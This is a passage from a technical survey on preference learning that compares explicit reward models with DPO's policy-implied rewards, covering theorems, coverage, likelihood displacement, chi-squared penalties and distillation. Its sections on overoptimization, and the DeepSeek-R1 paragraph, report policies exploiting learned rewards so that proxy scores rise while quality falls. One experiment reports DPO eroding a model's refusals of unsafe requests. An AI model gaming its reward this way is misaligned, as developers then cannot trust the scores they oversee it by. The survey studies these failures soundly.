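The reward model can use that feature directly, so for the first token it only has to learn $w_{\text{sparse}}$. The policy can't, because once $a$ is chosen, the term $w_{\text{dense}} \cdot \psi(a)$ is the same for every $b$, and normalization removes it from the choice of $b$. The term has to affect the choice of $a$ instead. The policy's weights for the first token are therefore $w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}}$, whose entries are generally all nonzero.

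Shi and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference between the true and the estimated reward margins on the training pairs. They prove that

$$\text{error}_{\text{explicit}} = O\!\left(\frac{k \log d}{n}\right), \qquad \text{error}_{\text{implied}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right).$$

Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have a hidden representation of size $d = 4096$. If 5% of the features matter, then $k \approx 205$ and $k \log d \approx 1{,}700$, compared with 4,096 for the policy-implied reward. The explicit model then needs about 2.4 times fewer pairs for the same error, ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

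Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model on a frozen network uses 4.2% to 7.5% of the network's features. That would make the factor between 1.6 and 2.9. The advantage disappears if the reward model uses more than about 12% of the features.

### How much depends on the estimator?

The explicit model's fast rate requires an estimator that is given $k$ and searches every set of $k$ features, which is not feasible for 205 features out of 4,096. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values (an $\ell_1$ penalty) is feasible, but the error bound is then only of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which shrinks much more slowly as data are added.

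The lower bound for the policy-implied reward also applies only to very large datasets, with $n$ of order $d^2 \log d$. For $d = 4096$ that is about 140 million pairs, while Swamy and colleagues had 93,000. At that size, the feasible estimator's $\ell_1$ guarantee is more than 100 times larger than $d/n$. The theorem proves an advantage only for the infeasible estimator, though the feasible one may do better than its guarantee.

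Developers normally fit reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, not with either of these estimators. The standard guarantee for maximum likelihood is of order $d/n$, the same as for DPO. The explicit model would then learn faster only if gradient descent found sparse solutions by itself, which the theorem doesn't address.

The policy's disadvantage also depends on having to learn $w_{\text{dense}}$ from the judges' choices. In this task, $w_{\text{dense}}$ depends on the features, not on the judges. A DPO estimator that was given $w_{\text{dense}}$ in advance and estimated only $k$ departures from it would achieve the explicit model's rate by the same proof.

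The training data are artificial too, since every response is a single token written twice. Both estimators are also given the correct weights for the second token. The theorem doesn't cover responses of three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains because $q^*$ always mixes the reward with the reference policy.

In a more realistic experiment, they trained GPT-2-large both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, using the same settings and 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained separate models on labels of which response was better and labels of which was safer. All the models ranked at least 85% of their training pairs correctly. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward outperformed the policy-implied one on both kinds of label.

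This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but it doesn't show that sparsity was the cause. The training setup didn't include a search for sparse weights. Dependence on wording would also produce this result, because with fewer training pairs, more of the test responses contain tokens that the policy has not trained on in a similar context. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, found a roughly constant gap between their policies when they reduced the data.

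### Rates that depend on β and the number of parameters

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had compared the two methods earlier, for rewards that are linear in $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d_P$ features, up to normalization. They measure how much expected reward the final policy loses compared with the best possible policy, and leave the KL penalty out of that measure. If both classes are correct, the loss from limited data is of order

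$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for two-stage RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

Both methods also lose something because they train with a KL penalty that the measure ignores.

With 4,096 features for each and $\beta = 0.1$, the expressions are 0.64 for RLHF and 4.1 for DPO at 10,000 pairs, and 0.064 and 0.041 at a million. The two are equal at about 410,000 pairs. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 4.1 does not constrain the actual loss. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better when there are fewer pairs than features, which they consider the usual case for language models, and that DPO does better when there are many more.

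There is reason to doubt this crossing. As Shi and colleagues note, the two methods estimate the same weights when the features are the same, so they should need the same amount of data. The two bounds probably have different rates at equal dimensions because of the worst cases they cover or the way they were proved.

The crossing also assumes that $\beta$ is fixed, and a fixed $\beta$ leaves DPO with a loss from the KL penalty that more data can't remove. Nika and colleagues recommend shrinking $\beta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. DPO's rate then becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison depends only on whether the reward or the policy has more dimensions.

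They extend their rates to tasks with many steps when each action has a predictable result, as in writing text, where each token extends the text so far. In multi-step tasks generally, they expect the policy to have more parameters than the reward, because it may need many to represent future value even if the reward is simple. This is the same argument as the Q-function account, but expressed as a number of parameters. Shi and colleagues' two-token task goes further, because the reward and the policy have equally many parameters and differ only in how many are nonzero.

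Nika and colleagues also agree with Shi and colleagues about misspecified rewards. If the best linear reward is off by up to $\epsilon$, RLHF's bound includes an extra $2\epsilon$ no matter how much data there is. DPO can avoid that error by lowering $\beta$ as the amount of data grows, provided its policy class still contains the optimal policy.

### Capacity and random labels

Zhang and colleagues, whose explicit models matched known preference probabilities more closely than DPO did, explain this by the number of functions each reward can express. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a finite set of preference functions that includes the true one. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, maximum likelihood finds a function whose average squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most

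$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and its square can't exceed 2 here. The bound is the same for both kinds of reward, so any difference must come from the size of $\mathcal{F}$. Zhang and colleagues argue that $\mathcal{F}$ is larger for the policy-implied reward, because that reward has a larger output layer and can assign a separate log-ratio to every token in every position.

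But the output layer makes little difference to the bound, because it accounts for less than a tenth of Pythia-1.4B's parameters. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is proportional to the number of parameters, and the two bounds differ by less than a tenth. At 4,700 pairs, both bounds are in the millions, although the quantity they bound is at most 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows how error scales rather than giving a sharp guarantee, and that their comparison holds only for models of the same size.

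Their random-label test, in which only the DPO policy memorized the labels, is more informative because it shows what training does. They multiplied the explicit reward by $\beta$ in the loss, as DPO does, so a simple difference in reward scale is unlikely to explain the result.

The learning rate is a more serious concern. Both rewards were trained at the explicit model's usual rate, which is ten times DPO's, so DPO might have memorized much less at its normal settings. A fairer test would tune each reward on real labels and then measure how quickly it fits random ones.

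Razin and colleagues' analysis of a training step suggests why the difference could still be real. In an explicit reward model, random labels on similar responses tend to cancel out. A policy can memorize one pair's label without disturbing the others, because long responses share few tokens in similar contexts.

### The classical rates in reverse

The results here suggest that a policy-implied reward does worse than an explicit one when preference pairs are scarce. If it behaved like naive Bayes, with its logarithmic rate, it should do best in that setting. But the explicit reward did better on small samples in Shi and colleagues' experiment, and Nika and colleagues' bounds favour RLHF there. In the random-label test, the policy-implied reward was the one that fitted noise. A tendency to fit noise usually goes with needing more data, which was logistic regression's weakness in the classical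 comparison.

The logarithms in the two theories have a similar origin, though. Naive Bayes learns quickly because it assumes that features are independent, and the sparse reward estimator does so because it assumes that few features matter. If these assumptions are false, naive Bayes may converge to a worse rule, and the sparse estimator has to leave out features that affect the reward. Neither rate comes simply from being generative or discriminative, and both of the rewards that Shi and colleagues compare are discriminative.

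Their construction can also be reversed to favor DPO. If $w_{\text{sparse}} - w_{\text{dense}}$ replaces $w_{\text{sparse}}$ in the reward, the dense terms cancel in the policy's weights for the first token, so those weights become sparse, while the reward model's weights become dense. DPO could then achieve the fast rate with a sparse estimator, and the explicit reward model would have the slow rate.

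So the theorem implies an advantage for explicit reward models only if real rewards are simpler than the token values they lead to. Shi and colleagues believe this is usually true, which seems plausible because a judge may care about a few qualities of an answer, while the value of an opening word depends on everything that might follow. But their sparsity figure of 4.2% to 7.5% is for rewards, and they give no such figure for $q^*$ in a real language model.

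## What happens to the policy trained with each reward?

A reward that ranks responses a few points more accurately doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Lin and colleagues tested this using iterative DPO, which repeats online DPO's cycle of sampling, ranking and training. They trained a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on UltraFeedback, both from an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent.

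| Reward that ranks the responses | Before training | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Policy-implied | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Both runs used fresh samples, so sampling can't explain the final difference of 2.7 points. Fresh samples ranked by the implied reward improved on plain DPO by only 1.0 point, so the choice of reward mattered more than the new responses did in this experiment. However, the experiment used a single small model, and the table has no error margins. The explicit model is also a second network with its own errors, whereas the implied reward mostly pushes the policy further in the direction it has already taken.

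Zhang and colleagues found a more even split in their experiment with known preferences. Win rates, as scored by the reward model that had supplied the labels, were 63.3% for offline DPO and 72.7% after three rounds of iterative DPO with an explicit model. Training on the original responses with the explicit model's probabilities as labels reached 68.0%, so about half of the gap closed without new sampling. The setting favours the explicit model somewhat, because the true preferences had the same Bradley-Terry form as that model.

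They also flipped some of the training labels. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, it fell to 11.3%, against 37.6% for offline DPO, and it got worse with every round. The resulting policy won only 17% of comparisons with the starting model. A reward that ranked responses at random should have left the policy about as good as it started, so the explicit reward must have learned a consistent preference for worse responses, which each round of sampling then reinforced.

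### Responses missing from the data

Fresh sampling also matters because a finite dataset can leave infinitely many optimal policies, a problem that has little to do with labels. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* with a prompt that has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, one won by each, and nothing about C. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of A and B. A policy that chooses A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that chooses each of them 1% of the time and C 98% of the time.

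*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a more accurate implied reward doesn't solve this. The proof assumes that the implied rewards are nearly correct on the data, including the per-prompt constant that the loss ignores. Suppose the reference policy chooses only A and B, and both implied rewards are too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, each probability is then $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times what it should be. The missing 9.5% must go to C, the only other response.

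Since the reference policy never chooses C, the KL divergence from it is now infinite, and the training objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite. If the reference policy gave C a probability of $10^{-40}$, this error would add about 0.85 to the penalty, which is still most of the range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

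A condition called *coverage* rules this out. A dataset drawn from the reference policy has global coverage if no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues prove that, under global coverage, DPO's loss in the objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implied reward on the data. For open-ended text, $C$ can be extremely large.

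Two-stage RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference policy. It estimates the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, so if the policy starts to produce response C, the penalty rises and pushes it back towards the reference policy. If the explicit rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$, and only policies within that distance count towards the coverage coefficient $C$.

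This requirement is weaker but can still be demanding. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that RLHF aims for can make a response $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as before. The comparison also assumes that explicit rewards are bounded and implied rewards are not. Song and colleagues point out that RLHF would fail in the same example if the reward model gave C an unlimited reward, but developers routinely prevent this by clipping or normalizing explicit rewards. RLHF's theoretical advantage therefore comes partly from sampling and partly from the bound on explicit rewards.

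Their experiments separate the two better. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the original pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. It needs no labels for these responses and no reward model. The table shows results for Pythia models summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
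|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

So fresh responses can raise the win rate by 4 to 6 points even if they add no information about preferences. HyPO still did worse than published results for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in two-stage RLHF. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward may generalize better, which would explain the remaining gap.

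Studies in 2024 were already commonly finding that PPO beats DPO. Xu and colleagues reported this result that year and argued that PPO rules out some of the undesirable policies that the DPO loss permits. Song and colleagues note that the example behind this argument needs arbitrarily large errors in the implied reward and judges whose preferences never vary, so they looked for an example that needs neither. More recent experiments often replace PPO with iterative or online DPO, including those by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 and earlier ones by Swamy and colleagues. This makes the cause of a performance gap easier to find, but provides less evidence about how DPO now compares with a well-tuned PPO pipeline.

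### When preferred responses lose probability

In the example with three responses, A and B both lost probability, although a judge had preferred each of them once. The same thing happens in real training runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss.

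Some decline is almost automatic. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before running DPO, so the reference policy already produces responses much like them. The average log-ratio over such responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

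which can't be positive. Any movement away from the reference policy makes its typical responses less likely on average.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, and it matters where that probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, so neither limited capacity nor conflict between examples could explain the drop. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and some of the lost probability went to "No" and "Never".

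The cause is partly geometric. Ordinary training moves the hidden representation in the direction $U_{y^+} - U_{y^-}$. Suppose the rows of $U$ lie on a line that runs from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the representation by $-1 - (-2) = 1$. Each word's score changes by its position times this movement, so "Yes" gains 1, "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2. The loss falls because "No" has gained relative to "Never", even though "Yes" has gained relative to both.

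If the pair had been "Yes" and "No", the same movement would have helped other words for agreement. Displacement is therefore most dangerous when the two responses are alike. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure likeness through the sums of the hidden representations at each position, $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

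A higher score (the letters stand for centered hidden embedding similarity) predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which the preferred response was a refusal. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. So a policy-implied reward can rank the training pairs better after DPO while the policy gets worse at the behaviour those pairs were meant to teach.

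The probability that preferred responses lose during training can also go to better responses. Song and colleagues simulated a task with 100 responses described by 16 features. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the comparisons covered only half of the responses. Both DPO and two-stage RLHF lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, so that a comparison gave no information about other responses, DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but regardless of whether they were good.

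### Optimizing too far

A policy can also get worse because training goes on for too long or with too weak a penalty. This is *overoptimization*: the reward that training uses continues to rise while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for explicit reward models. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges and labelled the data for a second reward model, against which they optimized. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

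$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve rises almost in proportion to $d$ at first, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses: DPO and the related IPO and SLiC. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so this isn't strong evidence for the exact formula. With a weak penalty, policies often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated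 almost immediately, while the largest hardly deteriorated when trained with IPO.

The causes may differ. An explicit reward model can overrate unfamiliar responses, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce them. DPO doesn't require sampling responses from the policy during training, so nothing corrects the policy when probability shifts to responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues showed this by training a small network on one comparison between two action sequences. All three losses led the network to give substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

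How far a policy can usefully move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and an average divergence of at most $K$, the gain in expected reward is at most

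$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof lets the policy use the comparisons in any way it likes, so in this model the limit is the same for DPO and for two-stage RLHF.

Swamy and colleagues used about 93,000 comparisons for Reddit summaries. With that many, the logarithm is only 12 even when $p = 1$, and ten times as many would raise the limit by 9%. Song and colleagues' DPO policies had divergences of 45 and 69 on the same kind of summaries, which suggests that much of the movement did not increase the reward. But a real network can learn about one response from comparisons between others, which the model excludes.

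However, the formula fit experimental results well. Aouad and colleagues labeled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained explicit reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those comparisons, and then optimized against the trained models. Growth with the square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The experiments did not include policy-implied rewards.

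### A stronger penalty

If both routes overoptimize, the KL penalty they share may be at fault. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak, and show what a suitable penalty has to measure. Let $e$ be the error of a reward on a response. Its average size on the policy's own responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

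The last factor is the error on the kind of responses in the data, which training makes small. The factor before it shows how much that error can grow, and it depends on the average probability ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when the average ratio is enormous. If a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that had a probability of $10^{-10}$, this adds only 0.18 to the KL divergence but a million to the average ratio.

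The average ratio is, up to a constant and a factor of two, the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues add this to the KL penalty and repeat the derivation of DPO. The result, *chi-squared preference optimization*, has the same loss as DPO but a different implied reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,(z + \log z), \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

They also clip the difference between the two rewards. In the opening example, training made the preferred response about 150 times as likely, which gave an implied reward of 0.5. Under the new formula, the same change would give about 15, so a policy can fit the same preferences with far smaller changes in probability. At the optimum, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to about 22,000 times as likely, while the combined penalty limits the increase to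 a factor on the order of 10.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses. The reference policy chooses a safe response with probability 1/2, two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$ each, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, and a fourth response with the remaining probability. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case nothing in the data shows which of them is good.

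Suppose it guesses wrong, with $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO chooses the bad rare response 60% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. Chi-squared preference optimization chooses the bad response 3% of the time and the safe one 93% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.47. Much of DPO's failure comes from the choice of $\beta$, since its expected reward would be 0.42 with a $\beta$ of about 0.22. But Huang and colleagues prove that, as data are added, DPO's best result approaches the safe response's reward far more slowly than chi-squared preference optimization's does.

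The general theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. The amount of data needed to do nearly as well as $\pi^*$ grows with the average ratio of $\pi^*$ alone, whereas for DPO it grows with the worst ratio in the whole policy class. The method is *pessimistic* in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning that it avoids responses the data cover poorly, including good ones. The guarantee requires the policy class to contain the optimal policy under the new penalty. It also gets exponentially weaker as the range of rewards grows, and the ideal $\beta$ depends on quantities that the developer doesn't know.

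Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for RLHF with an explicit reward model and a chi-squared penalty, so the correction isn't specific to implied rewards. In the example, two-stage RLHF with the same mistaken reward and a KL penalty would produce the same policy as DPO. This kind of overoptimization comes from the penalty, and changing the form of the reward would not remove it.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good teacher

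Ranking accuracy says little about how quickly a policy can learn from a reward. Consider a policy with a separate adjustable score for every response to a prompt. Leaving out the KL penalty, reinforcement learning changes the score of response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write have nearly the same reward, almost nothing changes, even if the reward ranks them perfectly.

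In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about *reward variance*, the variance of the reward over responses drawn from the policy. Training takes time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$ to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, where $V$ is the variance at the start, averaged over prompts. Dividing $V$ by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the reward used for training. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore train the policy more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate one gives a sufficiently high reward to one good response that the policy already writes fairly often.

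In one experiment, researchers used one reward model to define the true reward and trained five others on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy itself. They added a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but separated likely responses poorly. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they trained a Pythia-2.8B policy against each one and against the true reward.

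| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations rest on only six reward models,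 one of which was built to demonstrate the effect of low variance.

Reward accuracy mattered more as training went on, because policies trained on less accurate rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse. Rewards that did well on UltraFeedback responses but poorly on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Most comparisons between explicit and policy-implied rewards measure accuracy on responses from other models, so they may not predict which reward would train a given policy better.

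The best reward model for training also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, different policies did best with different reward models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward.

All of these rewards were explicit. For policy-implied rewards, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the accuracy of each DPO policy's own reward with that policy's win rate, and found little or no relationship. Accuracy is measured on pairs from the dataset, while win rate depends on the responses the policy writes, and DPO's loss only loosely connects the two. Reward variance can't explain the result, because DPO doesn't train by reinforcement learning against its reward. Variance also plays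 no direct part in iterative DPO, which uses a reward only to rank responses. There, as in best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate ranking of the policy's own responses would always select the best one.

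## Which alignment pipeline do the findings favour?

Developers need neither kind of learned reward for tasks where a program can check the answers, as unit tests do for code. For other tasks, the choice depends mainly on how far the policy's responses will move from those in the preference data and how much sampling a team can do.

| Pipeline | Preference data | Compute | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
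| Offline DPO | Pairs close to what the policy should write, ideally from the policy itself | Lowest | New prompts with familiar kinds of response |
| DPO with an explicit labeller | Enough pairs for a reward model that beats the policy's own reward on fresh samples | About three times offline DPO in one experiment | Changes in wording and style during training |
| Two-stage RLHF | As above, plus a budget for new labels as the policy changes | Usually highest | Long training runs, or several policies that share one reward |
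| Checkable rewards | None, but problems that the policy sometimes solves | High, mostly for sampling | Any wording, if the checker can read the answer |

These are rules of thumb, since most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### From offline DPO to reinforcement learning

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with known preferences, offline DPO took 0.92 hours on four GPUs, and three rounds of iterative DPO with an explicit labeller took 2.67 hours. The extra time is hard to justify if the pairs already come from the policy, because Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO then matched offline DPO but did not beat it when both started from the supervised model.

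Offline DPO also makes sense when a team has a strong policy but could only train a weak reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* favours it in this case of misspecification. A policy-implied reward may also score responses better when they differ by small errors or concern a new subject, though the evidence for new subjects is mixed.

If the policy's style will change, an explicit labeller is probably worth the extra effort. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO twice, changing only the reward that ranked the new responses. The average win rate was 63.3% for offline DPO, 66.8% for iterative DPO with the policy's own implied reward, and 72.7% for iterative DPO with an explicit reward model. So fresh samples added 3.5 points, and the explicit labeller added another 5.9. Lin and colleagues also found that the labeller mattered more than the samples. Both experiments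 used small models, and neither paper reports error margins for these win rates.

Two-stage RLHF with PPO scores new responses throughout training rather than in a few rounds, and it needs less coverage from the data. However, it needs more memory, for a reward model and usually a value network. Explicit rewards also suit it because they tend to have larger gaps between responses to the same prompt, which means more reward variance and faster reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues measured the typical gap between the rewards of two paired responses, in units of each reward's standard deviation. After training on chat, the gap on in-distribution data was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for policy-implied rewards, and it was larger for explicit models under every distribution shift too. These pairs came from datasets, though, and not from the policy in training.

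### What published recipes use

Developers often combine these pipelines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on mathematics and code with rule-based rewards. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can exploit them during long training, and because retraining them takes resources and complicates the pipeline. It still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which simple rules can't check.

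*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning that relies largely on checkable rewards. Many of its DPO pairs contain one answer from a large model and one from a much smaller model. Such pairs are easy to produce, but a reward can separate them by style alone, so they are poor training data for a scorer that must later compare answers from the same model.

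DPO is simple to run, but training on chat preferences with it can make a model worse at tasks whose answers a program could check. In Zhang and colleagues' larger experiments, DPO lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 28.1% to 21.8% for Mistral-7B and from 46.3% to 38.7% for Llama-3-8B. This is one argument for a later training stage with rewards based on checking the answers.

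### Distilling an explicit model into the policy

A team without the resources for repeated sampling can still use an explicit model by training the policy to reproduce that model's judgments on the original pairs. DPO instead sets a target preference probability of 1 for every pair, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each response appears in only one pair, a flexible enough policy reaches the lowest DPO loss by giving the rejected responses a probability of zero. The coefficient $\beta$ affects how quickly training approaches this solution but doesn't change the solution.

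Their alternative, *reward distillation*, minimizes

$$\Big(\big[r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y_2)\big] - \big[r_{\text{implied}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{implied}}(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The target is now finite, because a trained reward model gives finite scores. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and it can score the whole dataset once in advance. It can also score unlabelled pairs, so the policy can train on more responses than the judges saw. Fisch and colleagues prove that this loss leads to the optimal policy for the explicit reward if the pairs cover every possible response. No real dataset covers them all, so responses missing from the data are still a problem.

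Zhang and colleagues distil probabilities instead of rewards. Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), has three steps:

1. Train an explicit reward model on the preference pairs.
2. For each pair, use that model to compute $\hat p$, the probability that the response labelled as preferred is the better one.
3. Train the policy with the cross-entropy loss, replacing DPO's target of 1 with $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$.

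Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha = 0$ relies entirely on the explicit model.

In the pair from the beginning, the implied rewards differ by 0.7 and the policy's preference probability is 0.67. If the explicit model's probability were only 0.60, DPO would still widen the margin. DP3O with $\alpha = 0$ would narrow it, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ would widen it until the policy's probability reached 0.80. Reward distillation would aim for a difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, the same target as DP3O with $\alpha = 0$.

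The two losses differ on pairs with large margins. If the explicit margin is 6 and the policy's is 3, the squared loss is 9, the same as for margins of 3 and 0. The cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by only 0.04 in the first case and by 0.50 in the second. DP3O therefore gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The second win-rate column appears to compare the policy's responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

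| Method | Win rate against the starting policy | Win rate against preferred responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 h |
| Reward distillation | 79.5% | 49.7% | 1.54 h |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 h |
| Iterative DPO, explicit labeller | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 h |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable, which is fair for the first column of win rates but not for the second, where iterative DPO leads by 8 points. If time allows, the two methods can be combined. Iterative DPO reached an average win rate of 74.3% with DP3O's soft labels, compared with 72.7% with hard labels.

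The gains are smaller on public benchmarks. After training on UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 17.6% with DP3O, 15.1% with DPO and 16.6% with reward distillation. Llama-3-8B had 19.3% with DP3O, 18.2% with DPO and 17.3% with reward distillation. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, DP3O and DPO tied for both models.

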